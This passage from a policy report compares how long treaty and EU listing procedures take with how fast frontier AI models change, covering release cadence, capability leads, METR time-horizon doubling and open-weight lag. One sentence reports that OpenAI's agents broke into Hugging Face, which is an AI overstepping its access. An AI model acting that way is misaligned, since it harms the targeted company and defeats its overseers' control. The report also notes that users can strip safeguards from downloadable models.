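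Hallam and colleagues object that provisional control restricts a substance before anyone has examined it properly. They wrote during what they call a "regulatory panic" over new drugs, and they worried mainly about access to medicines. Their best example is ketamine, which doctors use as an anaesthetic in much of the developing world, often because they have no other. WHO's committee reviewed ketamine in 2006 and found that 70 of the 74 countries answering its questionnaire used it in treatment. The committee advised against international control then and again in 2012. China disagreed, and in 2014 formally asked for ketamine to be added to Schedule I, the strictest list of the 1971 convention.

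Under a full review, WHO gave its advice on that request before any vote. If governments had applied Schedule I controls before asking the experts, hospitals could have run short of an anaesthetic while waiting for the advice. Restricting an AI capability before expert review could similarly cut people off from its ordinary uses. For example, defenders need to find flaws in software as much as attackers do.

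The EU limits this danger by excluding some substances from its fast route. According to the European Parliament's summary of the 2017 regulation, the EU's agency may not carry out a risk assessment of an active ingredient in an authorised medicine or of a substance that the UN is close to deciding on. Such exclusions protect known uses without adding delay, but they don't protect uses that nobody has discovered yet.

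Some of the pressure for emergency powers came from neglect of the ordinary procedure. WHO's expert committee is supposed to meet at least every two years, but it once went six years without meeting for lack of money and staff, and governments then complained that it was slow. Paying for regular reviews would have shortened the wait without skipping any steps. The committee is now scheduled to meet every year, which suggests that this works.

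People who defend temporary control usually argue that a mistaken ban will expire by itself. In 2013, the European Commission proposed giving itself the power to take a drug off the consumer market within weeks if the drug posed an immediate risk. The ban would have lasted one year, while the agency completed its assessment, and would not have covered industrial or scientific uses. According to Varì and colleagues, it would also have applied directly in every member state, without national legislation. The procedure that began in 2018 contains no such ban.

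American experience only weakly supports this defence. Congress made the controls on mephedrone and MDPV permanent in July 2012, nine months after the temporary order. In February 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration placed all unlisted relatives of fentanyl under temporary control as a group, for two years. Congress extended that order repeatedly and made it permanent in July 2025. Legislators probably had good reasons in both cases, since the drugs were dangerous. Still, they rarely decide neutrally whether to keep a temporary control on something frightening, because any politician who lets it lapse will get the blame for what happens next.

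The notice period has sometimes been a better safeguard than the expiry date. In August 2016 the agency announced a temporary ban on the active ingredients of kratom, a plant that some people use for pain or to get off opioids. It withdrew the plan that October after a public outcry, before any control took effect. The 30 days' notice gave users and scientists time to object, but also gave sellers time to clear their stock.

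### Binding every party, including those that object

A treaty can save time by removing the right to refuse a listing. The Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, allows its parties to "adjust" the controls on a chemical it already covers. Under Article 2(9), the Secretariat sends out a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it. If the parties cannot reach consensus, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds majority that includes most developing and most developed countries. The decision binds every party six months after the depositary announces it, with no need for ratification and no right to opt out.

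In September 2007 the parties used this power to bring forward the phase-out of HCFCs, a group of refrigerants and foaming agents, by about ten years. The meeting opened on 17 September, so governments had to file their proposals by mid-March. The adjustment took effect on 14 May 2008, 14 months after the filing deadline. The treaty fixed twelve of those months, and no second group of countries became bound years later.

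Countries gave up their veto over adjustments, but an adjustment can only tighten or relax the controls on a chemical that is already in the Montreal Protocol. Adding a new chemical takes a full amendment, which binds a country only if it ratifies. The parties adopted such an amendment for HFCs, a later generation of refrigerants, in Kigali in October 2016. It took effect in January 2019, and only for the countries that had ratified it by then. The United States ratified it in 2022.

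The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further, because its simplified procedure also covers additions to its schedules, the lists of chemicals that countries must declare and open to inspection. Parties first used this procedure after the March 2018 attack in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union. No Novichoks were on the schedules at the time.

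The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding Novichok agents to the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists on 16 October 2018. Article XV gives the convention's Executive Council 90 days to make a recommendation, which it did on 14 January 2019. If no country objects within another 90 days, the change is approved and takes effect 180 days after the notice of approval, so the whole procedure can finish in about twelve months. If a country objects, as happened here, the proposal goes to the next yearly conference of all the parties. The conference approved it on 27 November 2019 together with a Russian proposal, and both took effect on 7 June 2020.

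The listing lag was just under 20 months, and the objection accounts for roughly eight of them. A typical Stockholm chemical takes five years, but this weapon had no commercial use and no industry to defend it, and there had been a recent victim. The recognition lag was much longer. A Soviet chemist had publicly revealed the programme in the early 1990s, and publishing the formulas in a schedule also risked telling others what to make.

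The delay also mattered less than it would have for a drug. The convention prohibits the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not a schedule names it, so the Salisbury attack was already a violation. The listing added declarations and inspections. Under a general ban like this, a slow list delays the monitoring of a new danger but not the prohibition. However, a general ban has to depend on an item's intended use, which is hard to verify when the same item has peaceful uses.

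### Leaving the decision to fewer governments

CITES parties can change the treaty's main appendices by post between conferences. Article XV(2) gives them 60 days to comment on a proposal and 30 more to object after seeing the comments. If nobody objects, the listing takes effect 90 days later, so the legal minimum is about six months. The minimum for the ordinary route is two months longer, and a government may first have to wait up to three years for a meeting.

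A single objection sends the proposal to a postal vote, which removes most of the speed advantage. At least half of all parties have to reply within 60 days, or the proposal waits for the next conference. Parties make almost all changes to Appendices I and II at their conferences, where delegates can negotiate amendments and trade support, so the postal route is better evidence of what the treaty permits than of what governments do.

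An Appendix III listing requires no vote. Senegal used one for kosso, a West African rosewood that loggers were cutting for the Chinese furniture market, and it took effect on 9 May 2016. That autumn's conference moved the tree to Appendix II, effective 2 January 2017. Senegal's listing therefore brought forward some international paperwork by almost eight months. It did not limit exports from neighbouring countries as the later listing did, but it had little downside and did not prevent the stronger control.

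A small group of states decides who goes on UN sanctions lists, which bind every member state. The Security Council's committee on Islamic State and al-Qaida has the same 15 members as the Council. Any UN member state can propose a name, and if no committee member objects within a set number of working days, all 193 member states must freeze that person's assets and refuse them entry. Listings need no expert review or ratification, and states cannot opt out.

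Because the committee decides by consensus, it can list someone quickly if no member objects, but a single objection can delay a listing for years. On 27 February 2019, France, Britain and the United States proposed listing Masood Azhar, the leader of a Pakistani militant group that had claimed a suicide bombing in Kashmir two weeks earlier. China put the request on hold in March but later dropped its opposition, and the committee listed him on 1 May, 63 days after the proposal. India had first requested the listing ten years earlier, in 2009, and China had also blocked later attempts. A country with both a veto and an interest in the item can keep it off the list indefinitely. This is a serious difficulty for AI because the leading developers are in the United States and China, both permanent members of the Council.

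The faster procedure also gave people no hearing before they were listed. In 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the EU's enforcement of one such listing because the man listed had had no chance to answer the case against him. The Security Council created an independent ombudsperson the following year to examine requests for removal. Because this review comes after the listing, it doesn't delay it, but a wrongly listed person remains under sanctions in the meantime.

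### The EU AI Act: a threshold in place of a nomination

The closest thing to a listing procedure for AI is in the EU's AI Act, which is a law of one jurisdiction rather than a treaty. The Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. These duties include risk assessment, risk mitigation and incident reporting, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

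Most models should enter this category without anyone nominating them. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will be met. The second condition matters because large training runs take months to plan. Developers reserve the computing power in advance, so they can know before training ends that a model will meet the threshold, according to the recital in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52*.

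In the inequality, this makes R negative and L close to zero. Legislators did the listing in advance when they set the threshold, so the rule covers each new model on the day it meets that threshold. None of the treaty procedures can match that, though a CITES listing of a whole family comes closest.

A computation threshold sacrifices accuracy for speed, because the amount of computation measures how much work went into a model and is a weak indicator of what the model can do. To correct for this, the AI Act lets a developer argue in its notification that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, using criteria that include the number of users, scalability and access to tools, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

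Designation is much closer to an ordinary listing. Somebody has to notice the model and make a case for designating it, and the Act sets no deadline for the Commission to decide. A panel of 60 independent scientists advises the Commission on matters including the classification of models, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. After the Commission designates a model, the developer must wait six months before asking for a reassessment and must bring new evidence. If the Commission upholds its decision, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. A wrong designation could therefore last for most of a model's commercial life.

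The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports the Commission's announcement that enforcement had started, which covered the scientific panel, a complaints tool and a channel for whistleblowers. The article mentions no model that the Commission had designated on its own initiative. There is therefore no case that shows how long the procedure takes, and the EU's drug directives are a reason not to assume that a step without a deadline will be quick.

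The obligations applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. The enforcement delay, E, was therefore twelve months for the first models under the rules. It should be much shorter for later models, because the office now has enforcement powers.

The Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, so American and Chinese developers that want European customers have to comply. The Act gives the EU no comparable power over developers that stay out of that market, and other governments have not committed to enforcing the same rules at home.

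## How quickly frontier AI changes: releases, leads, doubling times and copies

On most measures, frontier AI changes substantially in two to four months. OpenAI releases a new main model about every eleven weeks, and first place on a broad index of capability changes hands about every seven weeks. The length of task that the best models can complete doubles roughly every four months, and downloadable models trail the best closed ones by about four months. These intervals all depend on what researchers count, and several also depend on what companies decide to release.

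### Release intervals

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out in between. The median interval between these six launches was 77 days. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of the companies' own announcements.

This sequence leaves out smaller and specialised models. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), an article in the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, includes them and counts 44 models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta launched in 2026 up to 18 November. The averages in the lower rows of the table are the 322 days of that period divided by each count.

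| What counts as a release | Releases | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's main models, GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra | 7 | 78 days |
| Every OpenAI model in 2026 | 14 | 23 days |
| Every Anthropic model in 2026 | 12 | 27 days |
| Every Google model in 2026 | 11 | 29 days |
| Every model from the four companies in 2026 | 44 | 7 days |

OpenAI appears to release models more than three times as often if we count every version rather than only its main models. For Anthropic, the difference is a little under threefold, because its main models arrive about ten or eleven weeks apart. It released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, as METR researcher Ajeya Cotra notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November 2026, 69 days after Fable 5.1.

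Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names on the same day, Claude Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2. Mythos has fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and only verified organisations can use it. A treaty entry for "Fable 5.2" wouldn't cover this more dangerous version, much as listing one nitazene didn't cover the next.

Closed models also go out of service. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, 16 months after its launch. Most Stockholm listings take longer than that to become binding, so if a treaty had listed GPT-5 by name on a similar timescale, customers would lose access to the model before the listing became binding.

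### How long a leader stays in front

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI warns that a model's score can shift slightly when results for other models come in, because it estimates all the scores together.

GPT-4 led this index for about a year. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. Between February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026, the lead changed 17 times. The median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

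Many of these leads are small. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra took first place with 166 points, ahead of Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. Two points are worth about seven weeks of progress at the index's recent rate. The order also depends on the subject. Astra set a record in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164. A treaty that applied only to "the leading model" would therefore have to specify the subject in which the model leads.

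Both models have since lost their places. In November, the top two on Epoch's index were Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's work and found that neither of these two met the standard Epoch expects of its own employees. On a rival index from the company Artificial Analysis, Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon that month, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Google had first offered Carbon, as a preview, only in late October.

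The leading model can change often without changing which government has to act. Since 2023, American companies have developed every model at the frontier of Epoch's index. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. A control that bound the United States but not China would have covered every leading model, though Chinese developers would have reached the same level about seven months later, on average.

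### How METR measures a doubling time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, bases its doubling times on the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and their co-authors at METR (2025) proposed this measure, the 50% time horizon. They timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks, then gave the same tasks to AI models.

Each model attempted each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. The researchers then fitted a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the task's length. One way to write the curve is

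P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and b describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is h × 4^(−1/b), which is always shorter.

The doubling time between two models is the interval between their releases divided by log₂(h₂/h₁), where h₁ is the earlier model's horizon and h₂ is the later model's. METR estimated a horizon of 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. That is 1.17 doublings, or a doubling time of just over two months.

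But a single pair of models is a poor basis for a trend. Cotra gives the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours, which could mean anything from no growth since Opus 4.5 to a doubling every three weeks. METR therefore fits a line through many models, and its result depends on which years and tasks it includes.

The table gives the doubling times that METR (2026) published in January, when it replaced its set of test tasks.

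| Models in the fit | Old set, 170 tasks | New set, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The fits since 2019 agree partly because METR kept the old estimates for the earliest models. In the other rows, changing the tasks shortened the doubling time by about a fifth. The new tasks raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 minutes to 214 and lowered one GPT-4 version's from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, although neither model had changed. METR regards the new set as an improvement, but says its tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty.

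METR corrected its statistical model in March 2026, which lowered its recent horizon estimates by up to 20%. With a doubling time of four months, horizons grow enough to offset a 20% reduction in under six weeks, so the correction hardly affects the trend. Poleg reports that METR's later fits, which cover models up to April 2026, give a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023 and 188 days over all years.

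### When models outgrow the test

METR considered values above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had in early 2026. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, testers need enough tasks that the model fails, but the best models were completing nearly all of METR's tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the rest.

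Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) released an evaluation update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They added tasks that they estimate would take people far longer than the earlier ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week and that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. That doubling time, about 110 days, falls between METR's January estimates for the periods since 2024 and since 2023.

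Progress can also make a benchmark less useful within months. ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently AI systems learn to solve unfamiliar puzzles. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%. Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard testing software.

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 99.9% when it ran with an adapter that rival developers cannot use. If a treaty set its threshold at 80% on this benchmark, whether it covered Astra would depend on the software Astra ran with. The foundation behind the benchmark cautions that its closed puzzles lack the open-ended complexity of the real world, so high scores do not show that the corresponding work has become easy for AI.

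Developers publish some scores themselves, which makes quick gains harder to judge. Anthropic's score on FrontierSWE v2, a coding benchmark, rose from 56.3% with Fable 5.1 to 69.9% with Fable 5.2 ten weeks later, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

### Whether progress is speeding up

Epoch's index rose by about 8.1 points a year before April 2024 and has risen by about 15.3 points a year since, according to Aigazine. The faster rate has been steady. GPT-6 Astra reached 166 points 13 months after the release of GPT-5, which Epoch fixes at 150, a 16-point gain that is almost exactly on trend.

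The steady gain on Epoch's index and the exponential growth on METR's chart represent much the same pace of progress. Among the models METR has tested, about five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, according to Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At 15.3 points a year, the horizon would double about every 3.9 months. The steady gain is evidence against a recent acceleration at the frontier, but it does not mean that progress is slow.

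METR examined internal evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It concluded that capabilities at the company were advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a confidence interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Using AI in the research could account for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026). If progress across the whole frontier became twice as fast, a four-month doubling time would fall to two months.

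Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Naam points out that much of Anthropic's visible acceleration came from catching up with rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of it to faster growth in spending and other inputs. METR's result is a good reason not to assume that the four-month pace will last, but it doesn't establish a new pace for the industry.

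### Slower progress on real work

AI models do worse on ordinary work than on benchmark tasks of the same length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's agents complete the research tasks that its staff would otherwise do. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing certain software.

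METR's curve can convert these percentages into rough time horizons. The results below treat the two ranges as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, their midpoints on a logarithmic scale.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| b, the steepness of the curve | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's benchmark, but the 80% horizon barely moved. OpenAI's agents improved more on long tasks than on short ones, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length. The calculation is crude because it uses only two points for each month, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range OpenAI reported. Naam, in a more detailed analysis that adjusts for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, also puts OpenAI's 80% horizon at 16 minutes, and Google's at about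 nine.

Naam concludes that charts based on benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. He is right about the level of ability. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon is a working week on METR's tasks, almost twenty times the 133 minutes calculated for OpenAI's tasks. Part of the gap arises because METR bases task lengths on how long generally skilled programmers take, and a specialist may finish up to ten times faster.

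His argument about the rate of progress depends on the 80% success rate he uses. An employer who wants dependable work may need 80% or more, but an attacker who can tell whether an attempt worked can try again. Five independent attempts, each with a 35% chance of success, would succeed at least once 88% of the time. The faster-growing 50% horizon is probably the safer guide for capabilities that governments might want to restrict.

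Some abilities lag well behind. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models by trial and error most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and progress has been fastest there.

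Models also improve more slowly when they have to answer without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates that GPT-5.5 has a 50% horizon of about three minutes for such answers, and that the frontier horizon has doubled roughly once a year since 2019. This ability matters for safety because people cannot read reasoning that a model does not write down. An entry for this ability would have a capability cycle about three times as long as one for software tasks.

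### Copies that anyone can download

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months (Edwards and Emberson, 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*). In October 2025, Epoch had measured an average lag of three months.

The best closed model led the best open one by an average of eight points on Epoch's index. By Naam's conversion, that is 1.6 doublings, so the closed model could handle tasks about three times as long. At 15.3 points a year, the frontier would take about six months to gain eight points, longer than the four-month lag. The two figures can differ because closed models advance in jumps. When a much stronger closed model comes out, the gap in points widens at once, but the lag in months only starts to grow from that day.

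Models with equal scores may also differ in capability. Epoch warns that developers can optimise a model for particular benchmarks, which makes it look more capable than it is. If developers of open-weight models do this more than their rivals, the true lag is longer than four months. But a restricted capability is no longer controlled once it appears in a single downloadable model, so the average lag across models may overstate the time available.

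The lag between closed and open-weight models will grow if the companies closest to the frontier stop publishing their models, even if closed models improve no faster than before. TecAdmin lists eight flagship and mid-range models that American and Chinese companies launched between 9 and 18 November 2026, and nobody can download any of them. They include Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, a Chinese model priced far below its American rivals. Baidu did release a cheaper model for download that month, according to PYMNTS.

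### A pace that companies partly choose

OpenAI slowed parts of its work several times in 2026. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, it paused one kind of training for two weeks. In September it announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. It also abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Live Science reports that AI executives jointly called for a slowdown in research.

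These decisions did not leave an unusually long gap between OpenAI's main models. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, two days less than the earlier median gap. If OpenAI had also released GPT-6.1 Astra, there would have been two launches in that period instead of one. The cancellation therefore roughly doubled the release interval, but this is not evidence that the underlying technology had slowed.

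Holding back a finished model delays only public access to it, whereas pausing training delays the development of new capabilities. The forecaster Peter Wildeford points out, in a comment that Zvi quotes, that companies already have unreleased models stronger than their public ones. If outsiders learn of a capability only when a company launches a product, the company may already have had it for months and could have been using it internally all that time.

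Companies can also choose who gets access. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers, after the model found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in Firefox during testing. Restrictions like this keep a model off the open market while defenders use it, but they do not stop a competitor from building and publishing a similar one.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published some of the company's internal training curves and urged developers to adopt a shared measure of a model's prediction error as a basis for pacing safety work, according to Elbadil's *حرب النماذج المتقدمة تشتعل* (2026). Developers can measure this error during training, long before launch, so governments that received the figures could start preparing a control before the model was finished. However, a given level of error doesn't show which dangerous tasks the model will be able to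 do.

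## Comparing the two clocks: when would ordinary listing speed suffice?

The Stockholm procedure for PFHxS took about twenty times as long as open-weight AI developers now take to catch up with the best closed models. The procedure that brought two opioids under control in 2026 took less than twice that catch-up time, so nominating a capability a few months early would have made up the difference.

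The calculations use three lags. PFHxS became subject to a binding ban between 73 and 82 months after Norway nominated it in 2017, depending on the month of the nomination, so the calculations use 78 months, roughly the middle of that range. The opioids took seven months from WHO's review to legal effect. The American emergency order on mephedrone took six weeks, but it bound only the United States.

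### Cycles elapsed

Dividing a lag by the length of a capability cycle gives the number of cycles that pass before a listing binds anyone.

| Lag | Lead tenures (7 weeks each) | Main OpenAI releases (77 days apart) | Doublings of METR's time horizon (4 months each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFHxS, 78 months | 48 | 31 | 19.5 |
| Opioids of 2026, 7 months | 4.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| American emergency order, 6 weeks | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

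If an entry for one named model took as long to become binding as the PFHxS listing did, the lead among frontier models would change about 48 times in the meantime. At the pace of the opioid listings, it would change four or five times. Only the emergency order was fast enough that the named model would usually still be in the lead when the entry became binding.

The figure of 48 assumes six years of competition as close as it has been recently. GPT-4 led for about a year, and another firm's model could lead for as long.

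Multiplying out the doublings is much less reliable. 19.5 doublings would take models from one-hour tasks to tasks of about 740,000 hours, or some 370 years of full-time work. Nobody has timed a person on such a task, and it isn't clear what one would be. The result also depends too heavily on which of METR's doubling times is used to be useful. Over 78 months, a doubling time of 188 days gives growth of about 6,300 times, while 89 days gives more than 100 million times.

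At the same two doubling times, the length of tasks the best models can handle would grow by a factor of 2.2 or 5.5 over seven months. That range is narrow enough for treaty drafters to write a threshold that assumes two- to sixfold growth by the time it becomes binding.

### How much of the dangerous period a listing covers

Counting cycles treats every item as if it lost its importance at the same rate. A second calculation allows for items that stay dangerous for longer. If an item remains dangerous for H months after its nomination and the listing lag is L, then

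controlled share = 1 − L/H

when L is shorter than H, and zero otherwise. The table applies this to four items. The 50 years for the chemical and the five years for the chip are assumptions. The 16 months are the time between GPT-5's launch and its planned shutdown.

| Item | Dangerous for | Lag of 78 months | Lag of 7 months | Lag of 6 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent chemical | 50 years | 87% | 99% | Over 99% |
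| AI chip | 5 years | 0% | 88% | 98% |
| Closed model, while on sale | 16 months | 0% | 56% | 91% |
| Closed model, while in the lead | 7 weeks | 0% | 0% | 12% |

A wait of six and a half years is about an eighth of the period relevant to the chemical treaty, but it would be several times the lifetime of a closed AI model.

The formula assumes that the danger stays constant for H months and then stops. If the danger declines steadily to zero over those months, the share of the harm that falls after the listing binds is (1 − L/H)², and the 56% for a closed model drops to 32%. Carfentanil resembles this pattern, because most of its known British victims died in the year the EU's drug agency warned about it. The 87% for the chemical is also too high, because whatever factories released before the ban stays in the environment.

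The formula has a larger weakness when it is applied to downloadable models. Nobody can recall them, and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that users can also remove their safeguards. H could then be many years, and the formula would give nearly complete coverage for a listing that had almost no effect, because it measures how long a legal duty lasts and not whether anyone can carry it out.

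### The deadline set by open-weight copies

If the aim is to bind developers before copies spread, the listing has to satisfy

L ≤ warning time + open-weight lag

Warning time runs from the nomination to the first closed model with the capability. The open-weight lag runs from that model to the first downloadable one that matches it. Ordinary listing speed suffices if listing takes less time than these two periods combined. This follows from the earlier inequality, R + L + E < W, when the recognition lag R equals minus the warning time, the window W equals the open-weight lag, and the enforcement delay E is zero.

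| Listing lag | Warning needed if copies follow after 4 months | Warning needed if copies follow after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 78 months | 74 months | 71 months |
| 7 months | 3 months | None |
| 6 weeks | None, with 2.6 months to spare | None, with 5.6 months to spare |

The four-month column uses Epoch AI's average lag for general capability since January 2026. The lag seems to be longer for some specific abilities. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyberattack skills in October 2026 and about seven months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

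AISI tested cyber skills in two ways. On 70 short tasks, the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. In 2025, AISI measured gaps of six to ten months. It thinks its setup slightly underestimates the open models, so the true gap may be somewhat shorter.

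Whether the opioid procedure needs any warning depends on whether the figure is four months or seven. A treaty body should plan on four, because if it planned on an average, it would be late whenever the next open model arrived sooner than average.

Governments cannot get 74 months' warning of a new capability. For one that first appeared in November 2026, a government would have had to file the nomination in September 2020, two and a half years before GPT-4 came out. Governments could get three months' warning by requiring developers to report what they find during training, because developers test a model before they release it and already hold much of the evidence. If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, a capability three months away would appear in models whose horizon is about 1.7 times today's.

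The deadline changes again if the control applies to companies that run large data centres, since they can be regulated even when the model they run is downloadable. The control would work until models that fit on a home computer catch up, which Epoch found in August 2025 takes a year or less. The window could therefore last up to twelve months, which is long enough for the opioid procedure.

### The argument that law cannot keep up

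Gary Marchant argued in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* that technology is accelerating while legal oversight is "if anything, slowing down", because legislatures are gridlocked, regulation has ossified and courts take too long. Some problems therefore fall under obsolete rules, and others have no meaningful oversight.

The treaty records only partly support the claim that procedures are slowing down. The wait between a Stockholm vote and the official notice has grown since 2009. But CITES can list a species as quickly as it could in 2010, and the EU controls new drugs faster than it used to. These procedures have mostly kept the same pace or sped up a little, while frontier AI has moved faster.

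Applied to treaty lists, the argument has five premises:

- Listings take years.
- AI changes in months.
- A list names things that AI progress soon replaces.
- Controlling a thing is worthless once something better has overtaken it.
- Governments cannot shorten the procedure.

Listings take years under the Stockholm Convention, but not under every treaty. The opioids took seven months, and CITES can list a species in eight months. In those systems, the long waits come before a substance or species is nominated.

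Governments could also nominate a capability before any model has it, since a slow listing can still take effect in time if it starts early enough. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) cite a protocol on blinding laser weapons as a precedent for preventing the development of a dangerous technology. The protocol prohibits lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, so it describes what the weapon does and doesn't need to name a particular laser model.

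Early nomination faces two difficulties. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would prefer to limit AI training by what the finished system can do, but they say nobody can confidently predict that before training. Expert committees also want evidence of harm, and a capability that doesn't exist yet has caused none. Some members of the Stockholm committee would not accept toxicity inferred from similar chemicals, and forecasting a capability from a trend line requires a larger inference. A body that listed AI capabilities would need to write a rule on what forecasts count as evidence before the first dispute.

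### Slowing AI to fit the procedure

AI changes in months on most measures, though some abilities improve more slowly. The pace also depends partly on decisions by companies and governments, so they could close the gap between AI progress and treaty listings by slowing development.

Deliberate pacing could make a fast treaty procedure sufficient, but could hardly do the same for a slow one. With no warning, the opioid procedure would meet the deadline if the open-weight lag grew from four months to seven. For the PFHxS procedure to meet it, the lag would have to grow almost twentyfold, to six and a half years.

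The deadline also depends on who slows down. If only the leading closed developers do, others keep catching up, so the open-weight lag shrinks and the deadline comes sooner. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the pause elsewhere, they expect the next developer to catch up in "likely a couple of years". That would be enough time for a listing as fast as the Chemical Weapons Convention's listing of Novichok agents, which took 20 months, but not for a typical Stockholm listing.

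Neither government has agreed to anything like this. Before Trump and Xi met in autumn 2026, the Atlantic Council advised readers not to count on the two leaders to slow AI down, but not to rule it out. In September, their negotiators discussed an emergency mechanism for telling each other about serious AI incidents. It was still not operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). So even a mechanism for exchanging warnings, which would not limit development, had taken longer to set up than a typical model stays in first place.

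The US and Chinese leaders agreed at their November meeting that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC. No written statement recorded the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and says this "can't wait until 2027". Her proposal would involve only one country acting, so Scher and colleagues' six-month estimate applies.

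### Thresholds, permitted methods and chips

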